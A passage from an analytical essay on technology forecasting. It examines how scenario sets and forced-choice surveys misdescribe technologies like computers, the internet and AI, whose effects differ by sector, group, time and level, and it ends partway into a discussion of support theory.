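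Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000), in *Raising the Speed Limit*, agreed that information technology mattered but found the gains in total factor productivity concentrated in the industries that produced it. They saw little sign of such gains spreading to heavy users such as finance and services. The two papers disagree less than they first appear to, because a company that buys more computers can raise its output per hour by using more capital, without any rise in total factor productivity. Jorgenson and Stiroh's industry figures also stopped in 1996, too early to show most of the revival.

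Stiroh (2002) used later figures in *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* to trace virtually all of the acceleration to industries that made information technology or used it intensively. In *US Productivity Growth 1995–2000*, the McKinsey Global Institute (2001) placed nearly all of it in six sectors: retail, wholesale, securities trading, telecommunications, semiconductors and computer manufacturing. That result somewhat exaggerates the concentration, because gains in some of the remaining sectors cancelled losses in others. McKinsey attributed much of the retail gain to competition from Wal-Mart and better management. Hotels and retail banks had also invested heavily in computers, but their productivity growth did not pick up.

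In 1987, a natural pair of scenarios would have been "computers transform productivity" and "computers disappoint". By 2000, the first described wholesaling fairly well and the second described hotels. An investor, or a minister deciding which industries needed help, would have had to account for this difference between industries, though an economist who only wanted the national growth rate could have ignored it.

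### Worlds and inventions in one book

Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967) shows how much the form of a forecast affects what people can learn from it later. The book described a "standard world", which continued the main trends of the time without great surprises, and a set of "canonical variations" on it. In some variations the world became more integrated, in others more inward-looking, and in others more disordered. The book also listed one hundred technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely by the end of the century.

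Richard Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel judge each of the hundred innovations, and it decided that fewer than half had arrived by 2000. In computers and communications about 80 per cent had arrived, while the figure was below 50 per cent in every other field. Home computers and two-way pocket telephones had arrived, but artificial moons to light large areas at night had not. Albright attributed the success in computing to long-running trends, already visible in 1967, towards cheaper and more powerful equipment.

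The overall score alone would have hidden these differences in accuracy between fields. A reader who knew only that the list was less than half right might have dismissed its good forecasts for computers, or trusted its forecasts for medicine and space more than they deserved. Because the list consisted of separate items, Albright could group them by field afterward, although Kahn and Wiener had not planned for this.

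Nobody can score the worlds in the same way. By 2000 trade and finance had made much of the world more integrated, while the wars in the former Yugoslavia and central Africa were signs of disarray. Kahn and Wiener did not say how much integration would count, or whether a war in one region would outweigh a trade agreement in another. We can check individual figures, such as the projected national income of the Soviet Union, which no longer existed by then, but we cannot tell from a wrong figure which world came true. We also cannot average across the features of each world, because they came as a bundle and the book gave no weights for them.

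The comparison makes the list look a little better than it was. It is easier to tell whether a device exists than whether the world is integrated, and some of the items were vague enough that the panel had to use its judgement. Kahn and Wiener also used the label "very likely" without giving probabilities, so Albright could not check whether they had been as confident as they should have been, only that the label suited computing much better than the rest. Most of the items concerned what people would invent, with little about the inventions' effects. The panel could agree that home computers had arrived without deciding whether they had made anyone's work more or less centralised, which was the sort of question Leavitt and Whisler had tried to answer.

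## What did forecasters expect of the internet, and what happened?

Long before people asked whether computers would centralise companies, they asked much the same about the telephone. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, gathered their predictions in *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983). Researchers later copied his method to study what people had expected of the internet.

### The telephone

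As Book and Frontani explain in *Forecasting the Internet* (2002), Pool collected 186 predictions about the telephone from a 65-year period. He sorted them into four groups: uses of the telephone, changes in society, uses that would lead to such changes, and everything else. He thought the best predictions came from people who had considered the market and the engineering together.

Many predictions about the telephone were of opposing effects. According to Elon University's history of the telephone, people expected it to help both criminals and the police. They also expected it to ease loneliness, draw people out of the cities and promote world peace. Some predictions about the device itself were very good. In 1878 the journalist Kate Field wrote that two people hundreds of miles apart would one day see each other as they talked.

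The telephone reduced privacy in some ways and increased it in others. Many early callers had to telephone from the general store, where others could hear them, and operators listened in. On a "party line", several households shared a connection and could follow one another's calls. But the telephone let people exchange news without putting it in writing, and calls replaced some unexpected visits from relatives and salesmen. Pool gave more examples of opposite effects in his introduction to *The Social Impact of the Telephone* (1977). For instance, the telephone let a company hand authority to its branches, but also let head office supervise them more closely.

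In *Communications Technology and Land Use* (1980), Pool described how the telephone had opposite effects on cities in different periods. Around 1900, managers with telephones no longer had to work beside the factory, so companies moved their offices downtown and the centres grew denser. By the middle of the century, telephones were common enough to help both homes and workplaces leave the centre. The car probably did more than the telephone to spread cities out, so the size of this second effect is hard to judge.

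The geographer Jean Gottmann saw opposite effects even in the first period. *Technology and Cities* (Moss, 1998) quotes his view that the telephone had a "dual impact", because it let firms locate their offices away from their factories and also helped to gather offices in special districts.

### Two plans for the web

Book and Frontani applied Pool's method to 244 predictions about the internet from 1993 to 1995, taken mainly from newspapers and magazines such as Wired. They did not try to mark the predictions right or wrong, because most were too vague to measure. For example, Nicholas Negroponte of MIT predicted that users would send out software agents to assemble a personal newspaper. Some users soon had something similar, but Negroponte did not say how many people would have to do this for his prediction to count as true.

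Book and Frontani found two conflicting ideas of the internet in those years. Tim Berners-Lee, who created the World Wide Web at the CERN physics laboratory, wanted a free medium for serious ideas, where publishing would be as easy as reading. Marc Andreessen, a student at the University of Illinois, wanted a mass medium and thought it needed pictures. He helped write Mosaic, a graphical web browser released in 1993, and then left to build a commercial one. Berners-Lee worried that pictures would clog the network and that people would use the web for fun.

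They both got much of what they wanted. Mosaic used the protocols that Berners-Lee had given away, and the large audience it attracted gave more people a reason to publish. Book and Frontani conclude that the internet of 2002 would not have existed without both ideas. Today Wikipedia, which is free to read and which almost anyone can edit, runs on the same protocols as Amazon. If a scenario set had offered "a public library" and "a shopping centre" as rival futures for the web, the two together would have described it fairly well, but choosing only one would have left out much of what happened.

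Some people also expected networks to weaken the large corporation. In an August 1994 article preserved by Elon University, the information scholar Phil Agre compared this vision to Adam Smith's picture of a market of artisans and entrepreneurs. But he wrote that the evidence, "such as it is", mostly suggested that networks were decentralising day-to-day decisions while strengthening central management. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues later found two similar effects in manufacturing firms, though they traced them to different technologies.

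### One choice from each pair

From December 2009 to January 2010, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 895 people to choose between opposite futures for the internet in 2020. The questionnaire contained ten "tension pairs", each with two short scenarios on the same theme (Anderson and Rainie, *The Future of the Internet*, 2010). Respondents had to select the scenario they thought more likely in each pair and could then explain their choice in writing. Among them, 371 were experts who had regularly taken part in such surveys, and the rest came through other experts or through their own links with Pew.

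The first pair of scenarios concerned Nicholas Carr's 2008 article "Is Google Making Us Stupid?". Of the experts, 81 per cent chose the scenario in which the internet had enhanced human intelligence by 2020, and 16 per cent chose the one in which it had not and might even be lowering IQs. The table gives the figures for all respondents on this pair and three others.

| Theme | More popular outcome for 2020 | Opposite outcome |
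|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Internet use has enhanced it (76%) | It has not, and may be lowering IQs (21%) |
| Reading and writing | The internet has improved them (65%) | The internet has diminished them (32%) |
| Control of information | Few restrictions (61%) | Intermediaries control access (33%) |
| Anonymity | Still possible online (55%) | Sharply curtailed (41%) |

These figures hide a good deal of agreement between the two sides. Anderson and Rainie report that many respondents chose one scenario and then wrote that both outcomes were likely "to a degree", or that the outcome they expected was missing. Without a count, we cannot tell how much the percentages would have changed if the form had allowed "both". Andrew Nachison of the media company We Media wrote, "The answer is really: both". Marcel Bullinga, a Dutch futurist, expected Google to make people "stupid and intelligent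 at the same time", because they would forget how to read paper maps but get better at choosing a mortgage.

Other respondents explained how both could be true. Stephen Downes of Canada's National Research Council objected to treating intelligence as a single thing, since people might get worse at remembering facts and better at evaluating them. David Ellis of York University in Toronto expected strong students to use Google creatively and weaker ones to use it as a substitute for thinking. On reading and writing, Clay Shirky of New York University similarly thought long fiction would suffer, ordinary non-fiction would gain a little, and databases and charts would enter a golden age.

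Even if the forced choice is read as a question about the balance of effects, respondents had to decide for themselves how much each effect mattered, so two people who agreed about every effect could vote differently. Bullinga thought the gains would outweigh the losses, and a vote for "enhanced" would have represented him fairly, but to reach that view he had to decide how much map-reading matters compared with mortgages. Shirky suspected that the answers revealed more about the respondents than about the future, because literature students would see a loss where engineers saw a gain. Respondents must do the same weighing when a survey asks which AI scenario will prove the "best matching" one.

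The anonymity pair was flawed even without weights, because its two outcomes could both come true in different places. By 2020, anyone with some patience could still hide their identity with Tor, a system that passes internet traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers. Meanwhile, Chinese law required internet companies to collect users' real names. A respondent who foresaw both had to choose one or leave the question blank.

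Even when two outcomes exclude each other, the share of people who choose one is not its probability. If 100 people each give one outcome a 60 per cent chance and the other a 40 per cent chance, they will all choose the first, and the result will be 100 to 0. Etheredge recalls in *What Next?* (1997) that Pool once made a related point about his own forecasts. Faced with three possibilities with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, Pool would predict the third, but he would also predict that he was wrong, since the chance of one of the other two was 0.6. A tension pair lets a forecaster record the first prediction but not the second.

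Anderson and Rainie anticipated much of this. They warned participants that the choices would probably be a struggle, and hoped this would lead them to write fuller explanations. They describe the study as mainly a way to collect those explanations, and by that standard it worked well, since it drew hundreds of thoughtful answers. But people can repeat a percentage much more easily than several hundred comments, and the front page of the report carries a result of the vote, that experts expect the internet to enhance our intelligence.

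The percentages also come from an unusual group. Respondents volunteered after being invited by e-mail, Twitter or Facebook, and half of them had been online since 1992 or earlier. Anderson and Rainie say that the sample was not random and that the results apply to nobody outside it. They note that the experts and the other respondents gave similar answers, but this is only mildly reassuring, because many of the others were recruited through the experts' contacts. People who had spent twenty years building or studying the internet may well have been inclined to think it was good for the mind.

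In 2011 Pew and Elon asked whether the outcome would be mostly good or mostly bad for young people who are constantly online. *Millennials Will Benefit and Suffer Due to Their Hyperconnected Lives* (2012) reported that 55 per cent of respondents chose mostly good and 42 per cent mostly bad. It cautioned that many had chosen the good outcome out of hope and that others expected a combination, and it suggested that the true division was closer to 50–50. That adjustment may correct for wishful voting, but it still makes the respondents look like two opposing camps, when some of them expected both outcomes.

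### What the questions left out

*Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, December 2020) revisits eight predictions from four of these surveys and includes interviews with some of the people who made them. On the internet's effect on intelligence, it cites a 2019 research overview that found signs that internet use harmed attention, as Carr had argued, but also signs that it let people go beyond what they had learned, as the futurist Jamais Cascio had argued against him.

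Cascio himself thought the debate had been about the wrong thing. He told Vogels and colleagues that he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion. In the 2000s he had seen the internet as a way to find information, but it turned out to be more important as a way to deal with other people, and social media were very effective at making people angry. He added that if Carr had asked whether Facebook was making us stupid, it would be hard to answer no.

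The tension pairs were only part of the reason for this omission. A survey that asked for careful probabilities about IQ scores would also have missed anger, because its subject would still have been intelligence. At least one respondent had noticed the omission. Larry Press of California State University wrote in the 2010 survey that emotion and personality would probably change more than intelligence. The report included his comment, but none of the answer options on the form covered it.

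Social tolerance is a clearer case of a mixed outcome. In the survey of 2007–08, experts read a single scenario in which the internet had made people much more tolerant by 2020, with less violence, less sectarian strife and fewer hate crimes. Fifty-six per cent disagreed with it. One sceptic, the digital strategist Christine Boese, wrote that there was both more and less tolerance online, because people at every extreme could find support there. She later told Vogels and colleagues that by 2020 polarisation in the United States had gone much further than she had foreseen, but tolerance of some groups had also grown. Gallup's polls support her second claim, at least for same-sex marriage, which 40 per cent of Americans supported in 2008 and 67 per cent in 2020. It is still uncertain how much the internet contributed to either change.

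Some of the simple questions worked well. In 2011, 57 per cent of experts rejected the idea that English would become so indispensable online that it displaced other languages. David Clark, one of the internet's early engineers, explained in 2020 that it is easier for a thousand entrepreneurs to translate a web page into Chinese than for a billion Chinese people to learn English. The same reasoning applied in most large countries, so one answer could be roughly right for all of them. Another question from 2011 worked less well. Fifty-one per cent expected technology firms to protect their users from governments, but by 2020 whether firms did so depended heavily on the country and the firm.

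We cannot tell from the review how often the experts were right, because Vogels and colleagues chose the eight predictions and the interviewees afterwards.

### Cities, wages and jobs

Economic forecasts for the internet often began with the idea that it would make location unimportant, which the journalist Frances Cairncross made famous with her book *The Death of Distance* (1997). The technology writer George Gilder had gone further in 1995, predicting that "we are headed for the death of cities". One sceptic, in a reply kept by Elon University, argued that if cities were in danger, they had been in the same danger in 1940 and had survived.

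Moss argued that such forecasts rested on the untested assumptions that people handle information more efficiently on a screen than in person, care little about the social side of work, and work just as well anywhere. The economists Jess Gaspar and Edward Glaeser suggested in 1996 that electronic contact might even increase the demand for meetings. E-mail makes it easier to start relationships, some of which lead to meetings. Meeting is easier for people who live near each other, so better communications could make cities more valuable.

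Moss's evidence for this included an 11 per cent rise in the number of American conventions between 1992 and 1995, but this is weak support because the economy was recovering from a recession at the time. The location of software companies is more persuasive, since they clustered in places such as Silicon Valley, Seattle and Boston even though they had better access to the new networks than almost anyone.

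Banking shows how the internet's forerunners could both disperse and concentrate an industry. NationsBank closed or sold more than 200 branches in 1996, as customers turned to the telephone and the cash machine. The same technology let a bank run a much larger territory from one headquarters, so NationsBank's home city of Charlotte, North Carolina, grew into the country's third-largest banking centre. Location was coming to matter less to customers checking a balance, but more to people who hoped to become bank executives.

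A 1997 study that Moss cites found that advanced information infrastructure had become more evenly distributed across the United States, though big cities still had the best infrastructure. If distance had been the main thing holding back poorer places, their wages should have started to catch up.

Chris Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Shane Greenstein looked for this effect in *The Internet and Local Wages* (2012). They compared wage growth in American counties between 1995 and 2000 with local businesses' use of advanced internet technology, such as online commerce, which required substantial investment, unlike e-mail and browsing. The two were strongly correlated in only about 6 per cent of counties, which already had high incomes, educated workers, large populations and many industries that relied on computers, and there was no clear relationship elsewhere. Advanced internet use accounted for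 more than half of the gap in wage growth between those 6 per cent of counties and the rest.

This result fits poorly with the death of distance, but its scope is narrow. The study covers five years at the start of a boom, and electricity took much longer to change factories. Faster growth in a county may also have led businesses there to invest more, rather than the reverse, although Forman and colleagues tried to rule this out. And wages leave out much of what people in remote places gained, such as a wider choice of goods.

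Later research on broadband comes closer to isolating cause and effect. In *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (2015), Anders Akerman, Ingvil Gaarder and Magne Mogstad used a Norwegian public programme that brought broadband to different municipalities at different times, largely because funds were limited. As broadband arrived, skilled workers' wages and prospects improved, while those of unskilled workers worsened somewhat. Broadband helped people who did analytical work and replaced some who did routine tasks, much as Autor, Levy and Murnane had found for computers.

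The Norwegian pattern did not hold everywhere. In *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen (2019) compared places in twelve African countries before and after undersea cables brought faster connections. Employment rose in places connected to the cables, with little sign that the jobs had moved from other areas, and less-educated workers shared in the gain. New firms opened and existing ones exported more, which gave these workers openings they might not have had in Norway. A forecaster who expected broadband to have the same effect everywhere as in Norway would have been wrong about less-educated workers in these countries.

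## Can one scenario describe a technology whose effects differ by sector?

A profile is a list of a technology's effects, with one entry for each place, sector or group of people. A profile of how broadband affected less-educated workers would have needed separate entries for Norway and the African countries. Suppose AI could change each of five sectors slowly, moderately or rapidly. One possible profile is "software rapid, finance moderate, manufacturing moderate, retail slow, health care slow", and there are 3⁵ = 243 in total. A scenario set made up of "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" exactly describes only the three profiles in which every sector has the same entry, and not the 240 mixed ones.

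*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists, AI company employees and several other groups about three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030. Each scenario covers research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, and robots can help in any home or factory. No scenario combines rapid progress in programming with slow progress in robotics.

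Karger and colleagues told respondents that they might reasonably expect slow progress in some abilities and rapid progress in others, and asked them to pick the scenario that fitted best "on balance". That instruction makes the scenarios mutually exclusive, but it also makes their titles less informative. One simple way to choose a scenario is to score each sector 1 for slow, 2 for moderate or 3 for rapid, then round the average to the nearest whole number. Of the 243 profiles, 201 then count as moderate, including those with two slow sectors, two rapid sectors and only one moderate sector.

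### How often would all the sectors agree?

The number of mixed profiles would not matter if they were all very unlikely. Suppose that each of the five sectors has a 0.40 probability of changing slowly, 0.45 of changing moderately and 0.15 of changing rapidly. These figures are close to those economists gave the three scenarios in the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports 47 per cent for the moderate scenario and 14 per cent for the rapid one, which leaves 39 per cent for the slow one.

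If the sectors are independent, the probability that all five agree is

0.40⁵ + 0.45⁵ + 0.15⁵ ≈ 0.0102 + 0.0185 + 0.0001 ≈ 0.029,

or about 3 per cent.

The five sectors are not really independent, because they buy AI from many of the same developers and a recession would hit most of them at once. Suppose that, with probability 0.5, a common cause puts all five in the same category, and that otherwise they are independent. The probability that all five agree is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.029 ≈ 0.51, so the outcome is still mixed nearly half the time. For the sectors to agree 90 per cent of the time, the common cause would have to operate about 90 per cent of the time.

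The argument therefore depends on correlation, meaning how much news about one sector should change a forecast for another. Two forecasters could give the same probabilities for every sector and still disagree about whether three scenarios are enough.

It is also a simplification to assume that a common cause puts every sector in exactly the same category. More often, a shared influence pushes sectors by similar but not identical amounts. We can model this by treating progress in each sector as the sum of a shared part and a part specific to that sector, both normally distributed. The table includes a case in which progress in any two sectors has a correlation of 0.75, with the cut-offs between categories set so that each sector keeps the same three probabilities.

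| Link between the sectors | All five agree | At least one is slow and at least one is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 50% |
| Common cause half the time (correlation 0.5) | 51% | 25% |
| Shared influence (correlation 0.75) | 32% | 5% |

Exact agreement is rarer in the last row than in the one above, despite the higher correlation, because sectors near a cut-off can easily fall on different sides of it. But futures that mix the two extreme categories almost disappear. Most of the remaining mixtures combine neighbouring categories, and "somewhere between slow and moderate" would describe many of them quite well. A high correlation can therefore justify placing the future on a single scale without justifying the division of that scale into three categories.

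### Four ways for scenarios to overlap

Opposing scenarios can both come true in different sectors, for different people, at different times, or at different levels of the economy. A forecaster can make the scenarios mutually exclusive again by asking a narrower question that fixes the unit, the measure and the date, but that question always leaves something out.

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), about 40 per cent of American businesses in the information sector were using AI in the spring of 2026, against 34 per cent in finance and insurance and 14 per cent in retail. The scenarios "AI becomes an ordinary business tool" and "most businesses ignore AI" were therefore both partly true. A forecaster could instead ask what share of retail businesses will report using AI in a particular survey, and divide the range from 0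 to 100 per cent into bands. That works, but it requires a question for every sector, and combining the answers requires knowing how they are correlated. Asking only for the national rate is simpler, but that rate was about 20 per cent, which describes neither information nor retail.

Even one sector may be too broad for a single scenario. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the Census figures by the consultancy Kent Applied, reports that nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

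A technology can also help some people and harm others within the same sector. A 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, cited by Karger and colleagues, found a 13 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the American occupations most exposed to AI. Older workers saw little effect, and wages in those occupations rose. If AI was the cause, it reduced employment among beginners and may have helped some of their senior colleagues, so neither "AI takes jobs" nor "AI helps workers" would describe everyone in those occupations. The cause is uncertain because Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark that was largely unrelated to which firms had adopted AI.

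Scenarios for such a technology are mutually exclusive only if they describe a single group or a total, and a total can hide gains and losses that cancel out. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports a Census survey from the winter of 2025–26 in which 2.3 per cent of firms said that AI had increased their employment over the previous six months and 2.0 per cent said that it had reduced it. The difference of 0.3 percentage points would be the same if 0.3 per cent of firms had grown and none had shrunk. The survey counted firms, so these figures do not show how many jobs were involved. The remaining 95.7 per cent of firms reported no change, which suggests that AI had not yet had much effect on employment in either direction.

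Scenarios can also come true one after another. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Yet on average the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three. If they are right, a scenario in which AI changes little fits the first period well but the second less well.

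Fixing a date removes this overlap, but the choice of date can then decide the answer. If the forecast is tied to a published measure, the overlap can also return when the measure changes. In September 2025, a widely shared chart of Census data appeared to show large American firms using AI less. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, redrew it a year later and found that reported use among firms with at least 250 employees had risen from about 12 to about 40 per cent. Much of that rise came from a wording change in November 2025, when the Bureau stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function. But the share also rose from about 30 to 40 per cent between February and October 2026, under the same wording. The Bureau then replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the question.

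A forecaster worried about reversals can ask when something will first happen, such as the year when half of retail businesses will first report using AI. Only one year can be the first, but the answer does not show whether use later falls.

Differences between levels of the economy are the easiest to overlook, because the same event can look good for a firm and bad for its industry. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) examines 55,390 French manufacturing firms, of which 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. According to MIT News, hours worked at the adopting firms rose by 10.9 per cent, but a 20-percentage-point rise in robot use was associated with a 3.2 per cent fall in employment across the industry. The adopters grew largely at their competitors' expense. Firms that were already doing well may have been more likely to buy robots, so robots need not explain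 all of the difference. Still, "robots create jobs" and "robots destroy jobs" can both fit the same figures. The national effect could differ again, depending on whether displaced workers found jobs elsewhere. An industry total would be suitable for a minister, but it could badly mislead a manager deciding whether to buy a robot.

Whether a scenario comes true can depend on the unit of measurement, even when the subject and date are agreed. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025. About 18 per cent of American firms had adopted AI, 41 per cent of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. If a forecaster had offered three scenarios in which AI reached "less than a third", "between one and two thirds" or "more than two thirds" of the economy, each could be judged correct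 using one of these figures. Some of the gap reflects differences in wording and in who answered, but the unit matters within a single survey too. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts adoption at 18 per cent of firms, or 32 per cent when larger employers are given more weight.

### Does one factor drive everything?

A defender of scenario sets can accept all these examples and still argue that one underlying factor drives most of the effects. If AI systems become much more capable, they will probably change programming, law and medicine together. A single scale from little to great progress would then lose little information.

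Scenarios arranged on a single scale from slow to rapid can still allow for large differences between sectors. For example, 80 per cent of finance firms and 40 per cent of shops could use AI in a "rapid" scenario, compared with 40 and 15 per cent in a "slow" one. Adoption differs between the sectors but rises and falls together. The single scale fails only when one sector adopts AI faster than expected while another adopts it more slowly, or when the same progress helps one sector and hurts another.

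Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the Anthropic Institute, build scenarios on a scale of this sort. They assume a path for AI capabilities and use a model to derive its effects on growth, wages and unemployment. In the modest scenario for 2030, AI raises unemployment by only 0.1 percentage points and economic growth by less than 0.5 points. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and the economy grows by 15 per cent a year. The effects in each scenario are consistent with one another because they follow from the same path, but the model cannot establish that AI's abilities will advance together.

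Researchers have looked for such a common factor in benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models. They check whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for tests of different kinds.

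Other studies also found a strong common factor. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that a single weighted sum captured 79 per cent of the variation between models across twelve benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for ten benchmarks and 156 models. Zhu also found that a plain average of a model's other scores explained 77 per cent of the variation in results on four benchmarks meant to imitate paid or multi-step work. Using three factors raised this only to 81 per cent.

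Models also differ in ways that the common factor does not capture. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) rated models on a single scale and found that the ratings predicted test scores well, but they warn that one number cannot fully describe a model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the main component accounts for only about half of the variation in scores across a larger collection of tests. It also identifies a weaker component, on which models score highly if they are good at multi-step tasks but poor at vision and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models fitted that description best.

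Much of the correlation exists because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the main factor's share of the variation that the tests have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though the sample was too small to be sure that it fell at all. Forecasters should not simply discard the trend, since rapid progress in every field would produce the same pattern, but the trend alone does not establish a shared cause. If mathematics and vision had improved on two unrelated schedules, scores in the two would still correlate strongly across models, but a delay in one would not help us predict progress in the other. To choose between the rows of the table, we would need to know whether surprises in different fields tend to come together, and we have only one history to learn this from.

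Epoch AI frames the same uncertainty as a choice between "deep" and "contingent" explanations. In the deep explanation, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for the work. Present scores would look much the same either way, but if the contingent explanation is right and developers can no longer afford to work on everything, the abilities could diverge quickly. Epoch AI regards the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and Claude did not also become exceptional at mathematics.

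The common factor may have weakened when developers introduced models trained to reason at length. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component explained 92 per cent of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 per cent among four models released from September 2024 onwards. With so few models, this is a hint at most, and Zhu's much larger set of mid-2026 data still had a dominant factor.

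The bigger gap in the evidence is probably the choice of tests. Zhu's main analysis covers language models, leaves out the only benchmark that used images, and includes nothing on robots. The scenarios of Karger and colleagues group programming and legal research with unloading a dishwasher. Zhu's analysis therefore supports grouping the first two tasks far better than it supports grouping either with the third.

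### Adoption and its effects

AI adoption also looks fairly consistent with a single scale. In Allen's comparison of five large American industries, adoption grew in all five over the year to September 2025, with a median increase of 76 per cent and an increase of 127 per cent in finance. A separate survey of workers found the fastest growth in manufacturing, so the gaps between industries do not simply widen or stay fixed. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which uses spending records from the payments company Ramp, the information sector has had the highest adoption since 2023, and finance has stayed close behind.

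One underlying factor would produce roughly this pattern, with sectors rising together and their ranking staying fairly stable, but two or three years is a short time in which to see sectors diverge. The ranking also depends on the measure. Health care is below retail in the Ramp data, but in the Census survey health care is above the national average and retail is below it.

A single scale is hardest to justify for the effects of adoption. Employment at the French firms that bought robots moved in the opposite direction to employment at their competitors in the same industry. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to reduce employment at their firms, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 per cent. In the 1990s, American hotels and retail banks invested heavily in computers without achieving the productivity gains that wholesalers did. To predict those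 gains, a forecaster would have needed to know how each industry would use computers as well as how much it would spend on them.

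## Does the list of scenarios change the probabilities people give?

Even when exactly one scenario on a list must come true, the probabilities people give depend partly on how the list describes and divides the possibilities. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, but mostly with questions about medicine, politics and everyday life, so we have to judge how far their results apply to technology.

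### Detail makes a story seem likelier

A scenario that combines several features cannot be more likely than any one of them. If A is "AI does most programming by 2030" and B is "unemployment doubles by 2030", then P(A and B) ≤ P(A), because every future that contains both also contains A. But a story that includes both may be more coherent than A alone, and people tend to mistake that coherence for probability.

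Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this the conjunction fallacy. Their best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. Of 142 undergraduates, 85 per cent thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. Their answer would be sensible if they took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman told another group that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist. In that group, 57 per cent still rated the narrower description as more likely, compared with 82 per cent when the original wording was used with the same rating scale. Misreading may therefore explain some of the effect but not most of it.

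In July 1982 they also ran an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations that year. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of very high answers) was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. The average estimate for a large fall in American oil consumption was likewise higher when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices, at 0.36 per cent against 0.22.

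None of these forecasters contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. Readers of a scenario set are usually in the same position, since they get the whole story and nobody asks them about the outcome alone. But the estimates were tiny, and we can infer little from a threefold increase on 0.14 per cent about how far extra detail would raise the estimate for a scenario that people already give a 40 per cent chance.

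Tversky and Kahneman also warned that people who judge by scenarios favour an outcome with one plausible path to it over an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways. The mixed outcomes of a general-purpose technology are mostly of the second kind. In the five-sector example, each mixed profile is improbable and would make a dull story, but together they can easily be more likely than the three tidy ones.

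### What the list leaves out

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used one for a car that will not start, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, mischief, and "all other problems". They asked people how many failures out of 100 belonged to each branch.

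People who saw the full tree put about 8 of the 100 failures under "all other problems" and a combined 39 under the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Another group saw a tree without those three branches, so they should have put about 47 under "all other problems", but they put only 14 there. Most of the difference went to the branches still shown, and the battery's share grew from 26 to 43. Experienced mechanics did better, but even they gave "all other problems" only about half of what it should have had.

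Many scenario sets have no catch-all option, so respondents have to spread the probability of unlisted scenarios over the listed ones. Adding "none of these" helps, but a low probability for it is poor evidence that the list covers nearly every possibility.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested three possible reasons for the neglect: people may fail to think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. For example, someone who knows little about AI might reasonably assume that a research institute's scenarios cover the main possibilities. This becomes a problem when the institute then treats the answers as independent support for its choice of scenarios.

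### Splitting one possibility into several

If leaving an item off a list lowers its probability, dividing an item should raise it. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained both by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Each description has some "support", written s, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is

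P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

Now suppose A consists of two more specific possibilities, A₁ and A₂. Naming them reminds people of things they had overlooked and makes the rest more vivid, so the parts usually have at least as much support as the whole:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

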